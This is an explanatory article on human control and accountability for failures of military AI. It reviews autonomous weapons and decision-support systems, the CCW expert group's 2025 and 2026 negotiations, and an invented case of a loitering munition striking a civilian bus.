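# Human control and accountability for failures of military AI

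## What control, failure and accountability mean for military AI

Military AI is software that takes on work in war that people once did by eye and judgement, such as sorting surveillance images, proposing targets or, in some weapons, picking the thing to strike. Human control over such a system is people's ability to anticipate, direct and limit what it does and its effects. One reason governments give for keeping that control is that somebody should be able to answer when a system fails or its use breaks the law. Diplomats have discussed rules for the most autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty of 1980. But a conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

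### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Once someone switches it on, an autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage (apply force to) targets without a human operator intervening in those steps. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, describes the process in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure heat, shape, speed or radio signals, the system compares the readings with a "target profile" (a generalised description of a type of object), and a match triggers the strike. The user knows the profile but cannot know which object will match it, or exactly when and where. A weapon can work this way without AI, as a landmine does with a very crude profile.

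The Israeli Harpy is a working example. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. The manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), advertises a "fully autonomous" weapon that searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars, and IAI's website adds that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. These are marketing claims, but Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* also treats the Harpy of the early 1990s as arguably autonomous under the American definition.

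That definition comes from the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the White House ordered the Pentagon to review in 2026. A weapon with an override button is still autonomous under the directive if it can select and engage targets without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. "That formation of tanks" counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not, because it leaves the selection of particular tanks to the weapon.

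UN texts use the longer name "lethal autonomous weapons system" (LAWS). The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which worked from 2024 to 2026 on drafting elements of a possible agreement, settled on a characterization in September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, points out that this characterization is broad because it depends on what a system can do. Operators may use less autonomy than a system has. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can run a whole mission by itself but whose operators make the final decision on each target, according to the company's chief executive in 2023. When assigning blame, the mode in which people actually used a weapon matters more than how it is classified.

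A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project. Its main industry partner is the data company Palantir, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The US military uses it in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose the weapons for them in the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

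Autonomous weapons and decision support systems lead to harm by different routes. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, call the risk direct for autonomous weapons, because a false identification can lead straight to a strike, and indirect for decision support, because a person has to act on the false identification first. Admiral Brad Cooper relied on that difference in a March 2026 post quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". But CSET also describes an army corps that used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. At that pace, a person may approve whatever appears on the screen. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can make the human decision a formality.

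### The rules of attack and the chain of command

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how wars are fought. Three of its rules, all stated in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), apply to every attack. Distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps that planners and commanders must take to spare civilians, such as checking what the target is and calling off a strike when the facts change.

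Proportionality and precautions concern what people could expect and do before an attack. Civilian deaths are therefore a reason to ask whether an attack was unlawful, but do not prove that it was. Commanders who use an autonomous weapon have to judge much more in advance. In the ICRC's view, a commander who cannot know the particular target must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC thinks this is feasible only with tight limits on the weapon and the environment in which it is used.

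A chain of command is the line of authority that runs from a state's leadership through its commanders to the person who launches the weapon. Orders to attack pass down the chain, and reports pass back up. The chain matters for accountability because it shows who had the authority to order, refuse or stop an attack.

### Four kinds of event

In ordinary speech, any bad outcome involving a machine is a failure. The US Department of Defense uses the word almost as broadly, for any actual or perceived loss of intended function, and its list of causes includes human error, bad code, jamming, decoys and surprises on the battlefield. This broad definition suits engineers, who want fewer bad outcomes whatever the cause. It is less useful to an investigator, because different people are responsible for a coding error and a reckless order. The same difficulty arises in civilian AI, where *When AI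 Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) warns that errors, harms, risks and functionality failures are not interchangeable.

Four events need separate names here.

A malfunction is behaviour that departs from the system's specification. Suppose water gets into the receiver of a radar-hunting munition and the munition dives into an empty field. It has malfunctioned, but the crew used it properly, it hit nobody, and no one violated the law.

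An error within specification is a wrong result from a system that is performing as specified. Target-recognition systems have error rates, and an army that accepts a rate of one misidentification in a hundred accepts those errors in advance. If a munition then destroys an unattended civilian weather radar, the result is wrong even though every part worked. If the crew followed the manual, and the commander had checked the area and had good reason to expect only military radars in it, there was no misuse and perhaps no violation.

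Misuse is use outside the purpose or conditions that the designers or approving officials intended. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) distinguishes it from technical failure by whether the user means to use the output as the designer intended and whether the output itself is faulty. For example, a crew might launch a munition over snow when it is certified only for desert, and the munition might still find and destroy an enemy radar with no civilians for miles. The crew would have broken its own army's rules, but without a technical fault or a breach of IHL. A disputed real case is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone whose maker, STM, says that a human operator should carry out its strikes. Just Security recounts a 2021 UN report on its use in Libya against convoys and retreating troops without a data link to the operator. If that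 account is right, the forces there used the drone in a way STM had not intended, but STM disputes the claim that it acted autonomously.

A violation of the law is conduct by a person, an armed group or a state that breaches IHL. It can occur without any technical fault. For example, a commander might send the same munition against a minor radar on the roof of a crowded apartment block, expecting dozens of deaths for a small gain. The attack would be disproportionate even if the munition hit the antenna as designed and its manual allowed attacks on radars.

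Several of these events can occur together. The American directive also uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, but the term describes an outcome without specifying its cause. On the first day of the Iran campaign, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students. Klare cites press reports that an investigation had found the United States responsible. Neither the death toll nor that finding shows whether a component broke, a database was wrong or an officer ignored a warning.

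### Responsibility, accountability and liability

The word "responsible" in the Minab finding can mean more than one thing. A state or a person has responsibility for an outcome when others can properly attribute it to them, morally or legally. They face accountability when they are made to answer for the outcome through an inquiry, an explanation, a sanction or some form of repair. Liability is the narrower legal duty to bear punishment or pay compensation.

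Responsibility, accountability and liability do not always occur together. A programmer whose carelessness led to a death is responsible for it even if no inquiry ever discovers the mistake. A minister who explains a disaster to parliament and resigns has been held to account, perhaps without being legally liable. And a state can owe compensation even if none of its soldiers committed a crime, because a crime also requires a mental element, meaning the intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence that the law specifies.

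Diplomats tend to use "responsible" and "accountable" as a pair. The December 2025 draft of the GGE's *Rolling text* says that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain "responsible and accountable" for their decisions about these weapons, because responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. It defines neither word, but it requires states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations, which is accountability in the sense used here. Some philosophers and lawyers fear a "responsibility gap", in which someone ought to be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

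### Who might answer

The machine is not a candidate. The GGE's draft puts the duties of IHL on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals. That leaves six:

- The operator launches the weapon, and may be able to watch it and call it off.
- The commander orders the attack and usually decides the targets, the area and the time. American commanders must also use a weapon consistently with its testing, its approval and the training of its operators.
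- The developer designs the system, including the software that recognises targets, and knows most about how it performed in trials.
- The supplier sells the finished system and supports it, and may be the same company as the developer. Palantir's UK head, Louis Mosley, has said that accountability for Maven's use in combat lies with military organisations and called the system "a support tool", according to TechBriefly's *U.S. Defense Department formalizes Palantir's Maven system* (2026). That is a supplier's view of its own position.
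- The official who approved the system judged it fit for use. In the United States this means three senior officials, who must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The directive exempts some systems, among them supervised defences of bases and ships against sudden attack, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases.
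- The state acquires the weapon, fights the war and owes duties under international law in its own right.

### The bus case

The following case is invented.

An army is preparing an air raid and wants to destroy the enemy's air-defence radars first. It releases one loitering munition for two hours over an area of 10 by 10 kilometres. The munition has a receiver that detects radar transmissions. If a radar goes silent, the munition uses a camera and image-recognition software to search nearby for a vehicle that resembles a radar truck. If the software finds a match, the munition dives at the vehicle. The operator can cancel an attack while the radio link holds.

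Enemy jamming cuts the link after 50 minutes, and the munition keeps searching, as its designers intended. At 64 minutes it detects a radar, which then switches off. At 70 minutes it strikes a civilian bus with two air-conditioning units on the roof, about a kilometre from the radar, and kills 11 of the 26 people aboard. The local authorities had reopened the road to civilians that morning, but nobody in the attacking army knew.

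| Who | What they did | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, a software company | Built the image-recognition software | In 400 test runs with civilian vehicles the software took 6 for radar trucks, and 5 of those 6 had equipment on the roof. The contract allowed 8 mistakes. |
| Supplier, an arms manufacturer | Built and sold the munition and wrote the operators' manual | It had the full test report, but left the pattern of roof equipment out of the manual. |
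| Approving official at the defence ministry | Approved the munition for use against air-defence radars in areas without regular civilian traffic | The official had read a summary that gave an error rate of 1.5 per cent and no breakdown. |
| Commander of the brigade | Ordered the launch and set the area, the duration and the type of target | She knew that a main road crossed the area. A day-old intelligence report said it was closed to civilians. A reconnaissance drone could have checked in half an hour, but she judged that the delay would endanger the aircraft in the raid. |
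| Operator | Entered the settings, launched the munition and watched it until the link failed | He knew that it would choose its own target and keep searching without a link. He did not know about the roof equipment. |
| State | Bought the munition and reviewed its legality | The ministry held the full test report. Its lawyers had assumed that no civilians would be present. |

Much of this resembles existing equipment. The Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, flies for about two hours and carries roughly 8 kilograms of explosive, according to iHLS's *IAI Unveils New Loitering Munition*. Its operators can stop an attack at any stage, according to a company statement reported by the defence publisher Janes. With the invented munition, operators lose that ability when the link fails.

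The munition is an autonomous weapon under either definition, because the commander chose a type of target and the munition selected the specific object. In the United Nations transcript of the GGE's September 2026 session, the chair explains that a weapon still fits the characterization if it receives only a class of targets and itself determines which objects in that class to engage.

On the day of the strike, nobody knows why the munition mistook the bus for a radar truck. The software may have made one of the mistakes its contract allowed, or a camera damaged in flight may have sent it bad images.

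## Why negotiators tie human control to a person who can answer

In the bus case, the operator watched the munition for 50 minutes but could do nothing for the last 20, when it killed 11 people. It seems unfair to blame him for the strike, but it also seems wrong for an army to kill people on a bus without anyone having to answer for it. Negotiators who want rules on autonomous weapons often appeal to both intuitions. They argue that if people keep control of a weapon, somebody can fairly be held to account.

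### The argument

Delegates rarely spell out every step of the reasoning. In order, the steps are:

1. The law of war binds states, armed groups and people. It cannot bind a machine, and nobody can punish one.
2. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if that person could have foreseen it, at least in outline, and could have influenced it.
3. People who have lost control of a weapon can no longer foresee or influence what it does. If that is true of everyone involved, there is nobody to whom blame can properly attach.
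4. If nobody is open to blame, the threat of punishment stops deterring careless or cruel commanders, and victims have nobody from whom to demand an explanation or compensation.
5. States that want the law of war to keep its force must therefore keep people in control of weapons.

The definition of human control almost directly implies that losing control leads to misplaced blame. One could dispute the claims that blame always requires foresight and influence, and that deterrence and redress depend on having somebody to blame.

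People who expect to answer for a weapon's effects also have a reason to keep control of it. The brigade commander in the bus case might have spent half an hour on a reconnaissance flight if she had expected to explain the strike to an inquiry. But if an army blames only those who were in control when something went wrong, a cautious officer may prefer not to have control at that moment. To prevent this, officers must also answer for giving up control, for instance by launching a munition that they know will keep searching for targets after it loses its radio link.

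### From 2013 to the 2019 guiding principles

The argument is slightly older than the CCW talks. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked the Human Rights Council who would be responsible if a lethal robot killed unlawfully. He considered programmers, manufacturers, commanders and political leaders, and argued that using a weapon would be unethical and unlawful if no one could be held responsible for its consequences. That year Article 36, a British campaign group, began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Many states brought both Heyns's concern and Article 36's proposed remedy to the talks in Geneva.

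In 2019 the members of the CCW adopted 11 guiding principles. Under principle (b), humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines. Principle (d) calls for accountability under international law, including through a responsible chain of human command and control. Principle (c) covers "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms and should ensure that the use of a weapon is lawful. The principles do not require human control over the weapon itself, and they leave open what control people must have for it to be fair to hold them accountable.

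Delegations still treat the principles as common ground. In September 2026 Switzerland defended two disputed paragraphs of the GGE's draft by arguing that they followed principles (b) and (d). The United States wanted to delete "and accountable" and have the draft say that people remain "responsible" for their decisions because accountability cannot pass to machines. That would have brought the sentence closer to principle (b), but it would also have removed an explicit statement that people remain accountable.

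### How delegations made the case in September 2026

The GGE held its final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) provides a detailed account in transcripts produced by speech-recognition software. At the opening, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, warned that the machine-generated text is not an official record and that the UN secretariat has not checked it. The software made some obvious errors, usually writing "LAWS" as "laws" and once writing "IHL" as "I chair". Delegations' positions are clear enough, but individual words may be wrong, particularly where a delegate spoke through an interpreter.

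Panama tied control to accountability most directly. Its delegate wanted to keep the concept of human control because it is "necessary to determine who would be legally responsible" if an autonomous weapon's operations led to a war crime or another violation of IHL, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September. In the same debate, Mali pointed out that humans and states, not machines, take on the obligations of IHL. Sri Lanka argued that liability for war crimes depends on intent and knowledge, so if control is reduced to a technical exercise, it becomes very hard to attribute an algorithm's failure to a commander.

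Panama's word "determine" covers two tasks: ensuring that somebody meets the conditions for responsibility, and finding out afterwards who that was. Pakistan's delegate separated them on the morning of 2 September. Before an attack, the delegate argued, people must judge whether the weapon's effects will be lawful. They can do so only if they can anticipate what the system will do (predictability), and their judgement is meaningful only if the system consistently behaves that way (reliability). After an attack, investigators can establish who is accountable only if they can reconstruct what the system did (traceability) and understand why (explainability). In the United Nations transcript, the delegate calls these four concepts "the load-bearing connection" between the draft's requirements on control and its provisions on accountability. Brazil divided them in much the same way, and the ICRC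 called them "bridging concepts".

That afternoon the United Kingdom cautioned against expecting too much of traceability. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that "traceable", as a technical term, generally means that people can reconstruct an AI system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs, not that they can trace a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. In the bus case, a complete record might show that the software had mistaken two air-conditioning units for radar equipment, but it would not settle whether the developer, the approving official or the commander should answer for the mistake.

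Panama treats control as a condition for having somebody accountable, whereas the United Kingdom treats people as legally accountable from the start and control as the way they meet that responsibility. On 1 September the British delegate supported the draft's paragraphs on control because they reflected "how humans maintain legal accountability for the operation of a system". In the British account, the law applies to a "legal agent", a person or body with legal duties. The agent judges the expected effects of an attack, and measures of control put that judgement into practice. Some of these measures govern people, some are built into the weapon, and others limit where and how forces use it. This account spreads control over the weapon's whole life, so it includes people far from the battlefield. The delegate warned that focusing on responsibility at a single point in the life cycle would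 miss some of the governance that makes lawful use possible.

Mozambique's delegate said that increased autonomy should not create a gap in responsibility or accountability. Norway opposed changing "must" to "should" in the paragraph on individual accountability, because the paragraph was meant to avoid such a gap as machines take over tasks from humans. Bangladesh's delegate argued that if nobody can attribute an unlawful act to a person, nobody can establish responsibility, so accountability and deterrence weaken and the legal rule itself eventually loses authority. Bangladesh wanted the ordinary conditions of criminal responsibility to apply, rather than automatic liability for commanders, programmers, operators or manufacturers. It also wanted to stop anyone from using a weapon's autonomy as a "legal shield".

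Turkey was less sure that the law can provide what Bangladesh asked for. It accepted that individuals are criminally responsible for international crimes. But it called the law unsettled for attacks in which a system identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention, because it is unclear which individual would be responsible and on what factual basis. Turkey therefore wanted only a commitment that states "should" ensure individual accountability. Canada raised the related concern that a duty to "ensure" accountability could be read as a guarantee of a particular result, whereas existing law requires states to maintain institutions that can investigate and prosecute.

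The chair replied to Turkey that this difficulty was exactly why the draft included traceability, predictability and reliability. Good records and a predictable system make it easier to show what happened and what people could have expected, but they do not settle the legal questions of whose knowledge counts and how much of it a crime requires.

### The dispute over "human judgement and control"

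Even negotiators who accept the argument have to agree on how much control a person needs. Belgium and several other states began by asking for "meaningful human control". By September 2025 the drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and a group of delegations noted "growing convergence" around it in their *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). The convergence was partly one of wording, since delegations at that session were still debating what the phrase meant, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

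The draft report of July 2026 required "human judgement and control". In August the chair suggested changing this to "control and human judgement" and adding that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". Delegations spent much of 1 September on this proposal.

Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it might include control that a machine exercises over itself. It also wanted judgement to come first, because judgement settles what the law requires and control makes that judgement effective. China instead treated judgement as a part of control. The United Kingdom supported the new order, because compliance may require other kinds of control besides human mechanisms, so long as human judgement remains. These differences affect who answers for a failure. If a munition's software failed to confine it to a fixed area, investigators would look to the engineer who wrote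 the limit and the official who relied on it if the limit counted as control, but to the operator if only a supervising human did.

Israel supported the reversal for another reason. It feared that "human judgement and control", read as a single concept, would suggest that people control the system while it operates. In its view, people can exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon, without supervising it continuously. Singapore had the same concern about a proposal from Ireland, under which people would retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate thought this implied constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be unworkable in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. Finland observed that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort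 the attack.

These are good objections to constant control, but few delegations were asking for it. Norway and Pakistan, which both wanted strong language on the human role, said explicitly that they did not mean constant direct control. Norway read the Irish wording to mean only that when the law requires a fresh judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon then. Sri Lanka came closest to the position that Singapore and Israel feared, calling "indirect" control a legal loophole and arguing for continuous oversight, though it acknowledged the practicalities of operations.

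The ICRC took a middle position. Its delegate agreed that IHL does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon, but in the ICRC's view it does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. They can do this by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes.

Constant control and control over effects might each have saved the bus passengers, but at different moments and through different people. A rule of constant control would have required the munition to abandon its search when jamming cut the link at 50 minutes. A rule of control over effects might have led the commander to set the duration at one hour instead of two, or to draw the area to leave out the main road. An inquiry into constant control would concentrate on the operator and his link, whereas one into control over effects would start with the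 commander and then turn to what others had told her about the weapon.

The United States and Russia accept a human role but hold that existing law is enough. The American delegate said the rules on attack always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. The United States found the chair's wording too weak where it provided only that people "can" limit a weapon's effects, since in its view the law obliges them to do so as necessary. But it rejected an abstract duty to understand the weapon system, saying that IHL contains no such norm. Russia called human control an important element in complying with IHL and wanted each state to choose the form it takes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting later in September. Russia saw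 no convincing argument for new restrictions.

If they are right, a person answers for breaking the rules on distinction, proportionality or precautions, but never for a lack of control alone. If the commander in the bus case acted reasonably in trusting the report on the road and not waiting for the drone, she may have broken no rule, even though nobody controlled the munition when it hit the bus. A separate duty to keep control would also raise the question of whether she should have launched a weapon that nobody could recall once its link failed. The two camps are closer on this point than their speeches suggest, because a lawyer could raise much the same question under existing law, where the duty to take precautions also covers the choice of weapon.

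They are further apart on foresight. Israel argued that IHL requires reasonable efforts to assess civilian harm from the information available, but does not make the ability to anticipate a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. Its delegate said that unexpected things happen in battle and that a rule that assumed otherwise would be unrealistic. Two observers, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, gave the best reply. They conceded that IHL does not list predictability as a separate requirement, but said commanders cannot take precautions or weigh proportionality without some ability to foresee what an attack will do. Israel is right that the law does not demand certainty, but no one can make the reasonable assessment Israel thinks the law requires without knowing roughly what a weapon will do.

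Turkey and France proposed that systems should be "adequately" predictable, which would address the worry about certainty. Norway thought the word was unnecessary, since nobody reading the text in good faith would expect certainty, but was willing to consider adding it.

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair's summary to the preparatory meeting lists a requirement of control and human judgement, in that order, among the agreed elements. (The software rendered this as "controlling human judgment".) Austria welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and far-reaching changes in the last days. The November conference ended without a negotiating mandate. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) called the result only a minimal consensus, and Jurist attributed it to American and Russian opposition.

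### Accountability without control, and control without accountability

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the GGE in March that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only if there is meaningful human control over weapons. This is an especially sweeping version of the argument and, taken literally, it is too strong.

Strict liability is a legal duty to pay for harm without proof of fault. Under the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, a state that launches a satellite must compensate people on the ground if the satellite falls on them, however carefully its engineers worked. States could adopt the same rule for autonomous weapons. The families of the bus passengers would then receive compensation without having to prove that anyone could have foreseen or prevented the strike.

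The law of state responsibility already separates accountability from control to some extent, because a government may have to answer for soldiers it no longer controls. Turkey, which was cautious about blaming individuals, said it was well settled that a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

Redress and some deterrence are therefore possible without finding a person who was in control. A defence ministry that has to pay for every mistaken strike has a reason to ask why its software confuses civilian vehicles with radar trucks, and to stop buying the software if the answer is poor. Individual officers have a weaker incentive because the money comes from the treasury.

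Strict liability is a poor basis for punishment, however. Chile wanted to rule out reading "remain at all times responsible" as giving individuals an "objective" form of responsibility, apparently a literal translation of the Spanish term for strict liability. Its delegate insisted that an individual is responsible only if all the elements required by the applicable law are present. This is consistent with what Bangladesh said about automatic liability, and both positions seem right. A court that imprisoned the operator for deaths he could neither foresee nor prevent would be punishing him for having been on duty.

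Impunity is the opposite case. A soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian has full control over the act, yet may never face a court. IHLYI, an observer organisation, raised this problem on 2 September. Citing a 2024 ICRC report, its speaker said that deliberate violations are far too common and that states do too little to hold perpetrators to account. She also pointed to weak international cooperation over cases pending before the International Criminal Court. The perpetrator of a deliberate violation foresaw the harm and chose it, so impunity results from a lack of evidence, of a court with jurisdiction, or of a government willing to act, rather than from a lack of control.

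Some governments that endorse human control are reluctant to accept a duty to have ways of investigating violations. Russia asked the GGE to delete a paragraph requiring states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations because it saw the requirement as an attempt to interfere in their domestic affairs. The United States wanted "must" changed to "should" because it regarded such mechanisms as good practice, not an existing obligation. Pakistan answered that the paragraph left every state free to design its own procedure, and that customary law already includes a duty to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. The chair still cut the paragraph down to what he called its essence so that it would not interfere in internal matters, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. A state could therefore meet strict standards of human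 control and still have no serious way of finding out who misused that control.

Control and accountability can also end up with different people. The draft allowed "a human" to approve major changes to a weapon's mission while it was under way. Belgium's delegate said this human might work for the manufacturer and approve a change that the weapon itself had proposed. Belgium wanted the text to specify a person operating the system. Otherwise, the human in control could be someone outside the chain of command, while the commander remained answerable for an attack that person had altered.

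The argument for control still holds in a narrower form after these cases. Fair punishment requires individual control, although compensation and state responsibility do not. If an army wants to be able to punish its members fairly for what its weapons do, at least one member must be able to anticipate and limit the effects. That ability need not last until impact, because a commander who sets the target type, area and duration has already settled much of what can happen. There are also reasons for human control besides accountability. Norway gave three that would hold even if every violation went unpunished: humans should keep a central role in the use of force, they must interpret and apply the law, and they must be able to carry their judgements through to the weapon.

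Pakistan identified a problem with even the narrower argument. If the law requires only care, its delegate said, a diligent commander has met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing". A person can meet that standard of conduct without having capacity, which is an ability to act. The commander in the bus case had some capacity, since she could set the area and the duration. But nobody had told her that the software had trouble with roof equipment. If that problem caused the passengers' deaths, she could not have anticipated it, and the supplier's silence had reduced her control before she gave the order.

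## What must be in place before a system is used

In the bus case, whether the commander heard that the software had trouble with roof equipment depended on the people who wrote the contract, tested the software, approved the munition and edited the manual. They had all finished their work long before the raid. If a state wants someone to be answerable for a strike, it has to decide in advance who makes each of those choices, what they must know and how they record it.

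The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent three years trying to agree on what must be in place before a system is used. Its texts are not binding, so for now most requirements come from national rules.

### The responsibility clauses of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS divided its draft of 18 December 2025 into five parts, known as boxes. Box V contains five clauses on responsibility.

Clause 1 rules out passing responsibility to a machine and keeps states and people answerable for "their decisions with regard to LAWS" across the weapon's life cycle. The life-cycle language comes from guiding principle (b) of 2019, which SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reprints. Because the clause covers decisions, the official in the bus case remains responsible for approving the munition and the commander for launching it, but the clause does not make either of them responsible for the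 11 deaths. It also creates no new liability, since people answer only under the international law that already applies to them.

The clause does not mention companies. On 2 September 2026 the observer organisation IHLYI pointed out that the label "private sector" can cover individuals who design, program, test or support a weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, IHLYI's speaker wanted states to consider these individuals' responsibility too, where their conduct meets the legal standard.

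Clause 2 obliges states to hold individuals accountable "for the means or methods of warfare involving the use of LAWS". In the law of war, means are weapons and methods are ways of fighting with them. The phrase is awkward because people are accountable for how they use a weapon, not for the weapon itself. Ukraine therefore proposed "accountability for the use of means and methods". Its delegate also offered a wider version covering development, acquisition and use, but thought it unnecessary because the paragraph on legal reviews already dealt with the earlier stages. That reasoning is unconvincing because the duty to review weapons falls on the state, which can carry out a poor review without any individual having to answer for it. Under Ukraine's narrower wording, the clause would apply more clearly to the brigade commander and the operator than to the official who read only a summary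 of the tests.

Under Clause 2, one way to ensure accountability is to operate the weapon within "a responsible chain of human command and control". The Hague Regulations of 1907 already required militias to have a commander responsible for subordinates before their members could claim the rights of lawful fighters. Box III of the December draft also recommends, but does not require, that states have a human assess the legal obligations, in particular the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. The army in the bus case has such a chain of command, so an inquiry would know whom to question about the order. But the chain does not extend to the supplier, which left the roof equipment out of the manual and takes no orders from the brigade.

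Under clause 3, states "should" give the people who use the weapon interfaces they can understand, instructions consistent with IHL, and training in both the instructions and the weapon's limitations. Interfaces affect accountability because an operator who sees only the words "radar truck" has little reason to doubt the match. If the screen also shows the camera image, he can judge the match himself. The United States proposed wording that linked the clause to automation bias, and the United Kingdom supported it. The British delegate also wanted training to reach the whole chain of command, and operators in particular, because people exercise control at several points along it.

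However, instructors can teach a weapon's limitations only if they know what those are. Clause 3 does not require suppliers to hand over their test results. Box IV comes closer to such a requirement, because it asks states to use testing, guidance and training to make sure that the weapon's capabilities and limitations are understood.

Clause 4 obliges states to take "all appropriate steps" against violations of international law by people or on territory under their jurisdiction. States must prevent violations and suppress them, which means stopping them and, where the law provides for it, punishing them. Jurisdiction does not depend on military rank, so the clause covers a civilian engineer as well as a soldier. But carelessness in testing software is not usually a violation of international law, so in most cases the clause would not lead to a careless engineer being punished.

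Clause 5 requires "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that may involve violations of IHL. The word "may" sets a sensibly low threshold, since nobody knows immediately after a strike like the one on the bus whether there was a violation. An army could still avoid an investigation by deciding at once that the cause was purely technical. "Internal" means that the state investigates itself. Peru was willing to drop that word, which would leave room for outside bodies. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed adding a sentence asking states to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how the weapon had functioned.

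### What changed before adoption

By September 2026 the chair had turned the boxes into numbered paragraphs, but the numbers kept changing. The paragraph on legal reviews was number 39 on 2 September, 38 the next day and 37 on the last evening. A commentary that cites "paragraph 39" may therefore mean a different provision from paragraph 39 of the adopted report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3).

Much of the argument was over whether to use "shall", "should" or "must". In a treaty, "shall" normally creates an obligation, while "should" expresses a recommendation. The GGE was not writing a treaty, and "must" served as a compromise for duties that states already had. The United States told the chair that the whole text should state existing law accurately and make clear which parts were not law.

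Under a paragraph in the December draft, states "shall refrain from" manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they cannot use in compliance with IHL. On 3 September the chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. He removed the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations, according to the United Nations transcript. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal. The paragraph had applied directly to those who build, buy and sell weapons, so without it the text puts more emphasis on those who use them.

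The December draft used "should" in its paragraphs on bias, and Ukraine wanted a stronger verb. Its delegate argued that reducing bias is part of the duty to take precautions in attack. This argument is good when applied to automation bias, because an operator who approves every match has not verified the target.

By contrast, some states wanted to weaken the clauses on accountability and investigation. Turkey wanted the clause on individual accountability to say "should", the United States wanted the same word in the clause on investigations, and Russia wanted the investigation clause removed. Ukraine replied that the duties to suppress and investigate violations reflect customary law and so are not purely an internal matter. The chair's revision of 3 September kept both paragraphs but amended them to reflect differences in states' obligations.

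He also revised the draft to require only that a weapon's use and effects "can be understood", explaining that it is difficult to ensure that anyone actually understands a weapon. His later summary of the adopted report, in the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, uses the same wording. The difference would matter in the bus case, because the ministry held the full test report and somebody could have understood the software's weakness, although neither the commander nor the operator did.

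The ICRC objected to another omission in the December draft, which would have restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects". ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restore a limit to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and military radars. A tank is always a military objective, but a civilian bus carrying soldiers is one only while it carries them, and it may be back in civilian use by the time an autonomous weapon finds it. The ICRC's limit would leave a commander less to predict when she approved a target type. It would not have saved the passengers in the bus case, because the munition was permitted to target only radars and the software mistook the bus for one.

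Shortly before the GGE adopted the report, Turkey said it was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to the United Nations transcript. It read every "must" as reflecting existing obligations, which apply to each state only as far as that state has accepted them or international law otherwise binds it. Turkey named paragraphs 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42 in particular. The last two come near the end of the elements, where earlier drafts had dealt with responsibility, which suggests that at least some of the accountability provisions kept their "must".

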